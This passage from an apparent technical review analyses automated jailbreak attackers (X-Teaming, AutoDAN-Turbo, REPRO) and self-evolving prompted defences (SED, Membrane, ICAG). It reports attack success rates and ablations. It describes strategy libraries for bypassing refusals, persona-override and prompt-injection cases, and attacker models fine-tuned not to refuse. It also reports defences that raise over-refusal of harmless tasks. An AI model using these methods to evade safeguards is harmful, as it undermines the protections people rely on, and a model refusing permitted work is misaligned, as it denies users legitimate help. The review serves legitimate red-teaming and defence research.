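Rahman and colleagues tested how much the rewriting contributes, using a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained to resist multi-turn attacks. With ten plans per goal, the success rate was 70.7% without rewriting, 92.7% with one rewrite allowed and 97.6% with two. It fell to 90.2% with three or four, but the percentages fit a set of 41 goals, so the fall amounts to three goals and could be chance. The earlier rise is too large to dismiss as chance. However, going from ten plans to forty without rewriting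 also raised the rate from 70.7% to 97.6%. The experiment did not hold the number of messages constant, so the extra attempts alone may explain the gain from rewriting.

A long conversation can also go wrong in a way that rewriting the last message does not repair. X-Teaming's success rate without rewriting was 92.7% with eight turns and 87.8% with ten, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that the growing history distracts both models. *ATTCK-R* lets the attacker go back. Throughout the conversation, the attacker keeps a structured note that includes an estimate *ρᵢ* of its progress by turn *i* and an estimate *rᵢ* of how cooperative the target is. If it runs out of turns, it returns to

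$$t^*=\arg\max_i\ \rho_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad r_i\ge\epsilon,$$

the turn with the most progress at which the target was still cooperative enough, and continues from there with a new plan. No program solves this equation. A language model estimates both quantities and chooses the turn by reading the record, so a mistaken estimate sends the attacker back to the wrong place. In the paper's ablation, where its authors removed parts one at a time, going back mainly saved queries, while planning ahead and storing tactics raised the success rate. The method also needs an interface that lets the attacker restore an earlier state of the conversation.

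### Keeping a library of strategies

An attacker loses what it learned by reflecting on one goal when it starts the next, unless the system stores it. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores these lessons as strategies, and defines a strategy as any change to a prompt that raised its score. The attacker first works on 50 harmful requests without guidance, while the system logs each prompt, reply and score. The system then draws pairs of attempts from the log. When one attempt scored higher than the other, a language model compares the two prompts and records the difference as a strategy, with a name, a definition and an example.

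The system stores each strategy under the target's reply to the weaker prompt. When the target next refuses, the system finds the stored replies closest in meaning to the new one and selects the strategies under them that produced the largest score gains. If the best gain was above 5 points, the attacker uses that strategy directly. If the gains were between 2 and 5, it combines several strategies, and if all were below 2, the system instructs it to avoid them and try something else. Storing strategies by reply makes sense if similar strategies overcome similar refusals, whatever the request. Inferring a strategy from a higher score is less reliable, because the score may have risen for some other reason and the model has only two attempts to compare.

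With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma as the attacker, the success rate on HarmBench averaged 56.4% across eight targets. The next-best method, Rainbow Teaming, uses eight fixed strategies and averaged 33.1%. Using Llama 3 70B as the attacker raised the average only to 57.7%, which suggests that the library mattered more than the attacker's size. The library had grown over five passes through the same HarmBench requests, but the success rate was less than four percentage points lower on requests from other datasets. The attacks almost always failed against some targets, such as Claude 2.1, where the success rate was 1.6%.

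Once the library was built, successful attacks took 6.72 queries on average, compared with about 52 for TAP and PAIR, another method that refines one prompt at a time. The 6.72 average excludes building the library, which allowed up to 150 attempts on each of 400 requests in each of five passes, or at most 300,000 attempts.

Other models can also reuse the library. Liu, Li and colleagues took 21 strategies learned against Llama 2 7B and gave them to seven attackers, each facing seven targets. Without further learning, success rates ranged from 27.5% to 64.4%. When the attackers then kept learning, Llama 2 7B added no strategies against any target, while the other six added between 2 and 14 against each. A library can therefore stop growing because of the attacker's limits, even though the target still has weaknesses to find.

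A library can also fill up with near-duplicate entries. AutoDAN-Turbo shows the summarising model the existing entries and tells it not to repeat them. *ATTCK-R* adds a tactic only if it differs enough from those already stored, and records recurring failures as patterns to avoid.

### Evolving a population of prompts

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) combines stored strategies with an evolutionary search. The attacker is Mistral 7B, compressed to run on one consumer graphics card. The aim was to put the intelligence into the search procedure, so that a small model would only have to rewrite text on request. For each harmful goal, REPRO starts with 24 prompts and repeats the following cycle.

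1. The target answers each new prompt and a judge marks the reply. The search stops as soon as the judge accepts one.
2. REPRO selects the best prompts as parents and chooses a strategy for rewriting each.
3. The attacker rewrites the parents. It also combines two or three of them by identifying the technique in each and writing a new prompt that uses them together.
4. The attacker reviews the new prompts and keeps, revises or discards each one before the target sees any of them.
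5. The three best prompts survive unchanged, and new ones take the other 21 places.

Choosing the strategy is a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown odds. Playing the machine that has paid best so far earns a reliable return but reveals nothing about the others. REPRO gives each strategy *s* the weight

$$w_s=0.4\,\hat p_s(1+\bar c_s)+0.4\,r_s+0.2\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_s}}$$

and picks high-weight strategies more often. Here *p̂ₛ* is the strategy's estimated success rate, *c̄ₛ* its average score, and *rₛ* the overlap between its keywords and those in the latest analysis of failures. *N* counts all uses of all strategies and *Nₛ* the uses of this one, so the last term favours strategies that the search has neglected.

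Suppose that, after 40 uses in total, one strategy has succeeded in 12 of 20 tries and another has failed in both of its tries. REPRO's estimates of their success rates start from 50%, so they are now 59% and 25%. If we leave out *c̄ₛ* and *rₛ*, the weights are 0.32 for the first and 0.37 for the second. The second strategy gets the higher weight despite its failures because two tries are too few to rule it out. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the method a form of Thompson sampling, but Thompson sampling would draw a random value from the range of plausible success rates, while this formula uses the average and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

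The library began with 37 hand-written strategies and grew to 58, in 14 families, as the attacker wrote new ones based on the failure analysis. Grouping them lets the search drop a whole family that isn't working for a goal, instead of trying one close variant after another.

Populations of prompts tend to lose variety as the descendants of one good prompt take over. REPRO measures the average difference in meaning between its prompts and makes more and larger changes when that average falls. It also keeps templates that vary the structure, since prompts on different topics can still share one structure. When progress stalls, it restarts part of the search.

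REPRO succeeded on every goal against all 36 targets, from 11 model families, when its search could run until its own judge accepted a reply. The newest targets, such as Grok-4.1 and GPT-5-nano, date from 2025. Against four of the largest, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker model had 24 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

The median was 24 target queries per goal, based on the 211 goals, across five targets, for which query logs survive. The starting population was also 24 prompts, so the attack achieved most goals before any evolution. Up to eight of those prompts could come from a store of attacks that had worked on earlier goals, so the median reflects earlier successes as well as the quality of new prompts. The mean was 161 queries and the maximum 5,589. On a second benchmark, the median for GPT-4o-mini was 66 queries instead of 24. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this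 to harder goals, but the maximum of 100 iterations matches their ablation, which ran without the store, so starting without stored attacks may be part of the reason.

That ablation tested each component on 50 goals, with at most 100 iterations per goal. The table shows how many goals each version solved.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50 | 49 |
| No structured failure analysis | 50 | 47 |
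| No recombination of prompts | 45 | 45 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 44 | 45 |
| No protection for the best prompts | 45 | 47 |

Recombination and bandit choice each account for four to six goals. The differences were in the same direction on both targets, but each version ran only once, and no single comparison was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Structured failure analysis made no measurable difference. This component sorts refusals into six types, looks up a ranked list of strategies for each type, and records which ones it has already tried on the goal. Without it, the search solved just as many goals on GPT-4o-mini and, if anything, solved them sooner. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that 100 iterations may be too few for a component meant for hard goals, which is possible but untested. The result counts against the idea that a fixed table of refusal types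 and strategies improves on the feedback the attacker already receives about how each parent performed. It does not show that reading refusals is useless, since the attacker still had that feedback when the component was removed.

### When the attacker refuses or loses the goal

All of these methods need an attacker model that will write attacks, but a safety-trained model may refuse. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. *ATTCK-R* reports that most safety-trained models refuse the role, and that reproducible red-teaming therefore depends on whether a compliant model is available. FLIRT, X-Teaming and REPRO all used open-weight models as attackers. An operator who switches to a more capable model may get a weaker attacker, because the new model may refuse more often.

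A refusal by the attacker is easy to mistake for resistance by the target. Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter attacker to stop it refusing, then ran it for up to ten turns in each of 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. Gemini received no attack on those turns, so part of its measured resistance came from the attacker's refusals. Logging these refusals separately and leaving those turns out of the target's score corrects the error.

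During development, the same attacker sometimes drifted further from its assigned goal as a conversation went on. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to training on single prompts, and added an instruction to keep to the objective whatever the target's tone. Prompted attackers have no such training, but they may also drift when they read a long and friendly conversation. A judge that checks replies against the assigned goal will record drift as failure, which again makes the target look safer than it is, while one that checks only for harm, like FLIRT's classifiers, may record it as success. Comparing a sample of late prompts with the original goal would catch both errors.

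## Improving the defender between rounds

A prompted defender improves by turning attacks that got through into text that a model reads when later requests arrive. The simplest approach is to store the attacks themselves. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) checks both the target's input prompt and its reply. When the input check misses a jailbreak but the output check catches the harmful reply, the system stores the missed prompt and compares later prompts with it. Starting with an empty store, the system raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

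Stored prompts help most when attackers reuse the same wording. GuardrailAgent's full store also held summaries of attack strategies from research papers. With this store, it caught every attack built on two well-known fixed templates, but only 70% to 77% of the attacks from PAIR, which writes a new prompt for each goal. The defender has to record why an attack worked in order to stop reworded versions of it.

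Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a system by Le and colleagues, improves the defender in five steps. It stores a case where the defender failed, diagnoses the failure, writes a general rule, merges that rule with related ones, and retrieves the relevant rules for later requests.

### From a failure to a policy

SED works on episodes, each of which is one reply from a chatbot or one complete task, including tool calls, from an agent. After each episode, a judge reads the whole record and decides whether the target did something harmful. If so, the judge describes the harm and how the attack caused it, and quotes the evidence. SED stores this case in what the paper calls an episodic memory. It does not store harmless or refused episodes.

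Another model call, the synthesizer, then turns the case into at most three policies, each covering one way of failing. A policy has six parts:

$$p=(n,\,d,\,\sigma,\,D,\,R,\,h)$$

- *n* is a name and *d* a description of the weakness.
- *σ* is the scope, meaning the kind of request to which the policy applies.
- *D* is the set of conditions that signal an attack.
- *R* is the set of responses the target should give.
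- *h* is a note on how the original failure caused harm.

In one case, the target wrote election disinformation after the user told it to act as a version of itself without restrictions. The resulting policy applies to any request to set the guidelines aside, adopt an unrestricted persona and produce something the target would normally refuse. Under this policy, the target should reject the persona but still complete any harmless task in the request. Neither the policy's scope nor its prescribed responses mention elections, so it can also apply when an attacker uses the same trick for another purpose.

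For a prompt injection, the synthesizer's instructions call for a different response: ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task.

SED can learn only from harm that has already happened and that its judge detected. It gets no feedback from attacks it stops, unlike an attacker such as X-Teaming, which gets useful feedback from every refusal. It is also unclear how quickly SED reacts, because the published settings give both one and five as the number of failures it collects before writing policies.

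### Filing and fetching policies

If every failure added a policy, the library would fill up with near-copies. SED therefore keeps its policies in a tree, where each parent is a general rule that covers the more specific ones below it. To place a new policy, it converts the policy's name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and finds the five stored policies with the closest names. If even the best match scores below 0.55 on similarity, the new policy starts its own branch. Otherwise a model compares it with the tree and chooses one of four operations:

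- **Merge** folds the new policy into an existing one that covers the same failure.
- **Promote** makes the new policy the parent of a narrower existing one.
- **Group** places it beside related policies and, if necessary, rewrites their parent to cover them all.
- **Add** starts a new branch after all, because no existing policy is close enough.

On HarmBench, SED had stored 17 failures and 12 policies when Le and colleagues took a snapshot. For three agents that handled customer records, office workflows and code, it had stored 491 failures and 96 policies.

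Retrieval compares the new query *x* with the full text of each policy instead of its name:

$$s(x,p)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(\text{body}(p))\big)$$

Here *φ* produces the embedding, and the cosine is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. SED goes down the ranked list until it has three policies, taking no more than two with the same parent. For example, if the three best matches all concern role-play and share a parent, while the fourth concerns disinformation, SED takes the first, second and fourth. It also adds the nearest parent of each selected policy, in case the attack is a variant that no specific policy covers.

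The selected policies go into the target's system prompt under a fixed introduction. This introduction instructs the target to apply a policy only if the request falls within the policy's scope and asks for something harmful, and not to refuse because of fiction, role-play or urgency alone.

SED also tracks each policy's success rate and rewrites any policy that falls below 40% after at least five retrievals. The persona policy succeeded in 289 of 303 retrievals, or 95%. If a success only means that no harm followed, this rate is weak evidence that the policy helps, because the undefended target already resisted about three-quarters of the HarmBench attacks. A policy that did nothing could therefore stay well above 40% and never be rewritten.

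### Results against attackers that adapt

Le and colleagues tested SED against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming on HarmBench. Both sides adapt by prompting, with all weights fixed. The attackers revise their messages, and SED revises its library.

The most informative comparison is with *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which also retrieves safety rules. A model writes these rules in advance, using harmful examples and machine-made variations on them. Le and colleagues ran SafeHarbor with its released rules, so it didn't learn from its own failures during the test. It also uses a small trained network to score requests, so it isn't a purely prompted defence. The table shows attack success rates.

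| Target and attacker | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% (DRIFT) | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% (SafeHarbor) | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% (SafeHarbor) | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% (SafeHarbor) | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% (SafeHarbor) | 10.4% |
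| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% (SafeHarbor) | 10.5% |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SED, which learns from its own failures, reduced both success rates by more than four-fifths, far more than any other defence. On GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which resist more attacks unaided, SED still had the lowest rate in all four comparisons, but in three of them it beat SafeHarbor by only 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The smallest of these gaps could easily be due to chance.

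Le and colleagues also ran AutoDAN-Turbo on 100 goals against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without a defence, it succeeded on 98, half of them within three attempts. Against SED it succeeded on ten, with a median of 11.5 attempts. Several of those ten successes came at the start, when the library was still empty. The success rate over all 320 goals was higher, at 17.8%, even though early losses should matter less in a longer run. Later goals may have been harder to defend against, or the results may have varied between runs.

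### Which parts of the memory help

An ablation on DeepSeek-V4-Flash added the parts of the memory one at a time. The benchmarks included RedCode, which tests whether a coding agent will run risky code. The table again gives attack success rates.

| Memory | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Stored attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Policies written from those attacks | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
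| Policies organised in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Stored attacks alone account for about 70% of the total reduction against each adaptive attacker. This is plausible because the same attacker produced both the stored attacks and the later ones, so its most common tricks recurred. Writing and organising policies then more than halved the remaining attack success rate in every column.

Le and colleagues argue that a longer prompt can't explain these gains, because policies condense the stored attacks. This rules out length as the cause of the later improvements, but not of the first and largest one. The ablation doesn't include a fixed safety prompt of similar length, so it doesn't show how much a general reminder to be careful would have achieved.

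Another experiment tested whether the library needs to keep growing. X-Teaming, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacked GLM-5.2 over a series of HarmBench goals. It succeeded on 23.4% of them without a defence, 13.4% when SED stopped learning after the first 100 goals, and 9.4% when SED kept learning. These percentages fit 75, 43 and 30 successes out of 320.

Most of the protection therefore came from the first 100 goals. Continued learning prevented another 13 successful attacks, a useful gain if it can be replicated, but the experiment used only one series of goals. The frozen library also faced the same attacker that had supplied its lessons. A new kind of attacker would be a harder test, and probably a stronger reason to keep learning.

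### The cost to ordinary use

Policies learned from attacks can also block legitimate work. Le and colleagues built a library of 14 policies from 11 failures on the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step jobs for agents. They froze the library and tested it on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, where it raised over-refusal from 0% to 5.1% and lowered the average task score from 66.9% to 64.7%. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, a library of 40 policies reduced the share of requests answered from 97.6% to 96.0%.

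Letting SED keep learning on the harmless AgentHarm tasks lowered the score further, to 63.1%. Some of these tasks have a legitimate purpose but include a step that looks criminal by itself, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked these tasks as harmful, and SED wrote policies against them, which then blocked similar tasks. SED does not store refused episodes, so it cannot use these wrongful refusals to correct those policies.

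Continued learning helped against X-Teaming, but it also created more chances for the judge's false alarms to become policies. As a compromise between freezing the library and letting it grow unchecked, the operator could test each new policy on harmless tasks before using it.

SED balances protection and usefulness much better against prompt injections. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to redirect an agent, it reduced attack success from 49.0% to 0.4%. The agent completed 89.7% of its tasks without attacks, with or without SED. During attacks, SED raised the completion rate from 44.4% to 87.9%. Both protection and usefulness improve because SED's policies tell the agent to ignore the planted instruction and continue its task.

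### Storing the harmless case too

*Membrane* tries to prevent over-refusal by giving each rule an explicit exception. It is a separate guard that screens each request before it reaches the target. Each entry in its memory, called a cell, contains conditions for blocking a request and conditions for allowing a similar one. For example, a cell might block requests that use research as a pretext to get working details of a weapon, but allow brainstorming about how to protect people from one.

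Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one a harmless counterpart. After the guard judges both, the system records whether the guard let the harmful one through, blocked the harmless one, or got both right. A planner then decides whether to create a memory cell, update one, delete one that misled the guard, or leave the memory alone. If a change is needed, another model writes the text, and an ordinary program rejects entries that are malformed or too similar to existing ones. The memory can hold at most 200 cells.

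Unlike SED, Membrane can learn from a wrongful refusal by widening a cell's exceptions. It also files each cell under the method of attack, such as persuasion or role-play, so one cell can cover requests on unrelated topics.

A similarity search retrieves up to 15 cells, and a model called the retrieval critic then discards those that share only incidental wording with the request. The guard reads the remaining cells. No single cell determines the outcome, so a poor match need not cause a refusal.

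The paper's ablation measures how each part affects attack success and over-refusal. The figures are averages over direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Version of the guard | HarmBench: attacks succeed | HarmBench: over-refusal | AgentHarm: attacks succeed | AgentHarm: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Stored past cases | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
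| General rules for blocking | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Fields for blocking and allowing added | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| Learning from pairs added | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| Retrieval critic added | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

Turning stored cases into general rules cut HarmBench attack success from 42.4% to 15.5%, but raised over-refusal from 1.9% to 13.7%, because rules broad enough to cover new attacks also covered harmless requests. Allowing exceptions to the rules hardly helped until the system had harmless examples to base them on. Learning from pairs then cut over-refusal to 3.7% while keeping nearly all of the protection. This is the best evidence here that a defender should learn from harmless cases as well as attacks. The same breakdown would be useful for SED, whose ablation reports only attack success.

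In the main HarmBench test of Membrane, success rates for the six jailbreak methods ranged from 0.0% to 22.3%, and over-refusal ranged from 2.9% to 6.1%. Membrane reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 88.4% to 20.5%. This result isn't comparable with SED's 17.8%, because AutoDAN-Turbo developed its prompts against the unguarded target and did not adapt them to Membrane. On AgentHarm, Membrane still let through 53.2% of requests rewritten by PAP, a persuasion-based method.

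Letting the memory grow helped most against new kinds of attack. In each of 12 tests, the defender built its memory from five jailbreak methods and then faced a sixth. For PAP on AgentHarm, the attack success rate was 73.9% with a frozen memory and 34.5% by the end of a run with continued learning. Over-refusal in that test rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. It rose in 11 of the 12 tests, though usually by less, so pairing reduces but does not remove the trade-off between blocking attacks and allowing ordinary use.

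These tests also gave Membrane a harmless counterpart to every attack, which an operator would lack because a real attacker sends only the harmful prompt. A model could write the counterparts, as one did for HarmBench, but those rarely looked dangerous. Three annotators rated how harmful they appeared on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23.

Results on independently written prompts are more reassuring. On XSTest, the guard wrongly refused 16.0% of harmless prompts without the memory and 9.1% with it. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the memory lowered the rate from 56.9% to 33.5%. The guard blocked about as many plainly harmful XSTest prompts with the memory as without it. Its exceptions therefore also help with harmless requests that sound harmful, although refusing a third of those in OR-Bench-Hard would still be a problem in practice.

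### One rule per attack method

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* generalises in a simpler way, by recording how an attacker disguises a request but not what the attacker wants. Each rule contains a label for the method, a description of its structure and an instruction to refuse. A rule learned from a hacking request hidden in a story within a story can then stop a firearms request hidden the same way.

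A classifier labels each request as a known attack method, "other" or "benign". The system then retrieves at most two rules with that label or, if there are none, at most two for a similar method. A policy step instructs the target to answer, refuse gently or refuse outright. If the reply still scores at least 7 out of 10 for harmfulness, the system writes a new rule, and gives it a new label if the method is unfamiliar. It discards duplicates and keeps at most four rules per label.

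The paper tested this on four jailbreak methods that wrap a request in nested stories, code or scrambled text. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the methods succeeded 14.6% to 57.0% of the time without a defence and 0.4% to 3.5% of the time with it. On Gemini 3 Flash, where attacks arrived in batches of 20, almost none succeeded after the first batch.

Each method disguises every request in much the same way, which helps explain such quick learning. The memory started empty for each method, and the defender then faced only that method, so one good rule could cover the rest of the test. AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming change their approach when it fails, so they are a harder test of whether a rule generalises.

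Three of the four methods have a reported success rate of 0.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, which is lower than the 0.2% that a single success among the benchmark's 520 requests would give. The figures could be averages over several runs, but the paper describes one stream of requests per method.

Over-refusal increased as the memory grew, although the abstract states that it does not. In the paper's appendix, the system wrongly refused 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts with an empty memory and 9.6% after learning from all four attack methods. The paper attributes the increase to the classifier, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But a false label triggers no rule while the memory is empty, so these mistakes lead to refusals only once rules have accumulated.

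### One fixed prompt or retrieved rules

Instead of retrieving rules for each request, the operator can put every rule into one system prompt. The operator can read and test this prompt as a single text, move it to another model without extra software, and be certain that no relevant rule is missing. But because every rule accompanies every request, the operator has to repeat the whole over-refusal test after each change. With retrieval, a new rule affects only the requests it is retrieved for.

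A long list can also make each rule less effective. When the multi-agent system added all of its rules to each prompt instead of selecting two, attack success rose substantially on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper attributes this to the target no longer identifying which rule applied. The result is direct evidence for retrieving a few rules per prompt, but it comes from one type of attack and two small models, and a larger model may handle a long list better.

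In the same experiment, the small targets often complied with the attack unless the policy step had turned the retrieved rules from reminders into a definite order to refuse. SED relies on reminders for chatbots, and its larger targets usually follow them. In one conversation, however, the target declined to write a database attack and then gave one as an example of the syntax. A fixed prompt would not solve this, because the target already had a relevant policy and did not follow it.

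Retrieval can also fail to fetch a policy that covers the attack, and Le and colleagues found that it often did when the attack took an unfamiliar form. Injections should be especially difficult, because SED chooses policies by comparing them with the user's request, while the attack may be in a document the agent hasn't opened yet. SED's success on AgentDojo suggests that its policies were general enough to help with almost any task, in which case they could just as well be in a fixed prompt.

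Retrieval also did little to keep SED's policies away from harmless requests. In the WildJailbreak test, the search selected policies to add to all 250 harmless prompts. Membrane's retrieval critic is a better safeguard here because it checks whether a rule is relevant as well as which rules are closest.

For a library as small as SED's 12 HarmBench policies, I think a fixed prompt is the better starting point. Retrieval becomes more attractive when there are hundreds of rules, or when the rules start to interfere with one another. A direct test would run the same target with all 12 policies and then with only the retrieved ones, and compare attack success and over-refusal. SED's ablation doesn't include this comparison, so we don't know how much its retrieval step contributes.

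## A complete run that evolves a system prompt

The In-Context Adversarial Game (ICAG) gathers everything its defender learns into one system prompt, while an attacker keeps rewriting jailbreaks to get past that prompt. Zhou, Han and colleagues measured the attack success rate before the attacker joined and after ten rounds against it, so their results show how much the contest adds to what the defender achieves alone.

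### One round, step by step

The game starts with 80 jailbreak prompts that people wrote and shared online, each combined with a harmful question. GPT-3.5 plays both attacker and defender. One round, which the paper calls an iteration, runs as follows.

1. The target answers every prompt under its current system prompt, and a judge separates the attacks that succeeded from those that failed.
2. For each failed prompt, the system finds the five successful prompts closest to it in meaning and picks one at random.
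3. The attacker compares the two prompts and works out why one succeeded. It records the reason as a general rule, called an insight, in a shared list. It can add an insight, or edit, delete or endorse an existing one.
4. The attacker rewrites the failed prompt to apply one of the insights, using the successful prompt as a reference. It may make up to three rewrites.
5. The defender takes the prompts that now succeed. It sets each one beside a similar, less harmful prompt that failed, and writes one new strategy for stopping the attack.
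6. The defender merges these strategies into its own list of rules, using the same four operations. The list becomes the target's system prompt for the next round.

Pairing each failed prompt with a similar successful one keeps the differences small, which should make the cause of success easier to spot. AutoDAN-Turbo similarly infers its strategies from pairs, and the same doubt applies to it.

The attacker learns only by comparison, while the defender also reflects on individual failures. Zhou and colleagues designed them differently because they expect a language model to contain more knowledge about resisting jailbreaks than about writing them.

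In addition to the reflective attacks, Zhou and colleagues ran AutoDAN on six harmful questions during training, so some of what the defender learned may have come from AutoDAN's prompts and not from the rewriting. AutoDAN, an older method than AutoDAN-Turbo, evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm and ranks them by how probable they make a compliant reply. That ranking requires a model's internal probabilities, which the user of a closed model usually can't see.

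The attacker, GPT-3.5, might refuse to write attacks, so each request to it ends with a string found by GCG, a method that computes gradients through open-weight models. No weights change during the game, but the game depends on two methods that need more than a model's replies.

### What the finished prompts contain

Zhou and colleagues print an example of the finished system prompt for each target. Llama 3's has two rules, GPT-3.5's has four, Mistral's has 18 and Vicuna's has 22. The targets that failed more often have longer lists, as expected, since each successful attack is a reason to write another rule. The instructions forbid new rules once the list has more than ten, but the defender evidently did not keep to this limit.

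Many of the rules require things that a language model cannot do just by following a prompt. Mistral's list includes multi-factor authentication and real-time monitoring for anomalies, and Vicuna's includes tracking how quickly a user consumes tokens. GPT-3.5's includes flagging suspicious requests for human review, although the experiment had no reviewer. The defender seems to have written advice for an engineer designing a safe product rather than instructions for the target model. Such rules may still make the target more cautious, but they give it no usable way to tell an attack from an ordinary request.

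Other rules make exceptions for harmless questions. Vicuna's prompt allows those about pet care, bereavement and financial advice, and Mistral's allows those about fiction, history and non-violent games. These exceptions probably come from the harmless training prompts that the defender used to correct over-refusal.

### The test

The four targets were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and Vicuna. Llama 3 8B also judged the attacks during the game, so it graded its own replies when it was the target. GPT-4o judged the final test.

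Zhou and colleagues tested each defence against ten attacks. Five of them start from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions:

- GCG adds a machine-found string to the request.
- PAIR refines one prompt over repeated attempts.
- AutoDAN evolves a prompt, as it does in training.
- ICA (in-context attack) puts examples of successful jailbreaks before the request.
- Combination 2 stacks several simple tricks in a single prompt.

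The other five attacks use the 75 jailbreak prompts held back from training. One sends them unchanged, three combine them with GCG, ICA or Combination 2, and the last has ICAG's attacker rewrite them. AutoDAN and ICAG's attacker had also supplied training attacks, so the defender had already encountered the methods used in these two tests.

### How much the contest adds

The table shows the average success rate over the ten attacks. At iteration 0 the defender has written its first rules, but the attacker has not yet rewritten anything.

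| Target | No defence | Iteration 0 | Iteration 5 | Iteration 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.68% | 0.86% | 0.73% | 0.48% |
| Llama 3 | 1.54% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Mistral | 75.55% | 57.32% | 55.94% | 58.45% |
| Vicuna | 64.48% | 55.67% | 51.81% | 50.64% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first system prompt, before the rounds against the attacker begin. On GPT-3.5, that prompt lowered the rate by 39.82 points, out of a total drop of 40.20 (99%). On Mistral, it lowered the rate by 18 points, and ten rounds against the attacker then raised it by one point. Vicuna is the only model on which the rounds contributed a sizeable share of the drop, about 5 of 14 points.

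GPT-3.5's rate nearly halved between iteration 0 and iteration 10, but the drop of 0.38 points amounts to roughly 14 to 20 replies of the 4,000 or so cases each target was tested on. A judge that wrongly marked one reply in 200 as harmful could produce a difference of that size.

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the test by combining the 75 held-out jailbreaks with another five harmful questions. This time they also reported results for three other prompted defences. Goal Prioritization instructs the target to put safety before helpfulness, Self Reminder derives an instruction from known jailbreaks in a single pass, and in-context defence (ICD) shows the target examples of refusals. The figures are averages over five attacks.

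| Defence | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.35% | 3.95% | 84.27% | 76.43% |
| Goal Prioritization | 16.27% | 1.28% | 81.12% | 76.69% |
| Self Reminder | 3.41% | 0.16% | 80.38% | 76.00% |
| ICD | 17.55% | 0.16% | 89.12% | 74.88% |
| ICAG, iteration 0 | 1.28% | 0.64% | 75.09% | 74.03% |
| ICAG, iteration 10 | 0.64% | 0.21% | 77.33% | 71.84% |

The results follow the same pattern. Iteration 0 already beat all three rivals on every target except Llama 3, where almost no attack worked. Ten rounds then improved the result slightly on Vicuna and worsened it by two points on Mistral. Even in the best result on Vicuna, more than seven in ten attacks succeeded.

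About three-fifths of the fall in GPT-3.5's average attack success rate comes from one attack, Combination 2. With these questions, it succeeded 82.1% of the time without a defence and 4.8% of the time at iteration 0.

### Why the later rounds achieved so little

ICAG's attacker was too weak for the defender to learn much from it. When the attacker rewrote the held-out jailbreaks, their success rate against undefended GPT-3.5 fell from 10.4% to 5.6%. The rewrites did better than the originals on the other three models, reaching 85.3% on Mistral and 83.5% on Vicuna. But Combination 2, a fixed recipe that doesn't learn, did better than the rewrites on all four models, so the attacker was far from the inner maximum of the min-max problem.

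A contest also needs a target that is neither too easy nor too hard to jailbreak. Against GPT-3.5 with the iteration 0 prompt, none of the attacker's rewrites of the held-out jailbreaks worked on the second set of questions. In an earlier version of the paper, the game against Llama 2 stopped after one round because the defender had no successful training attacks left to study.

With Mistral and Vicuna, by contrast, the defender had plenty of failures to study, but its rules often didn't change what the target did. On Mistral, even the attacks that the defender was training against succeeded more often on the second set of questions, rising from 71.2% at iteration 0 to 76.3% at iteration 10.

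Zhou and colleagues suggest that small models have weaknesses a prompt cannot repair. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024), a later study of a different attack, supports this for Mistral. In its tests, the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's reply, and the defences put worked examples in the prompt. Every defence did much worse on Mistral 7B than on the other models.

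In Zhou and colleagues' results, a defender that studies a set of known jailbreaks can write a system prompt that protects GPT-3.5 well and Mistral and Vicuna a little. The repeated contest between attacker and defender then adds a modest gain on one of the four targets. These results support a narrower claim than the one Zhou and colleagues make, which is that ICAG's strength comes from the repeated contest because both sides become more capable with every cycle.

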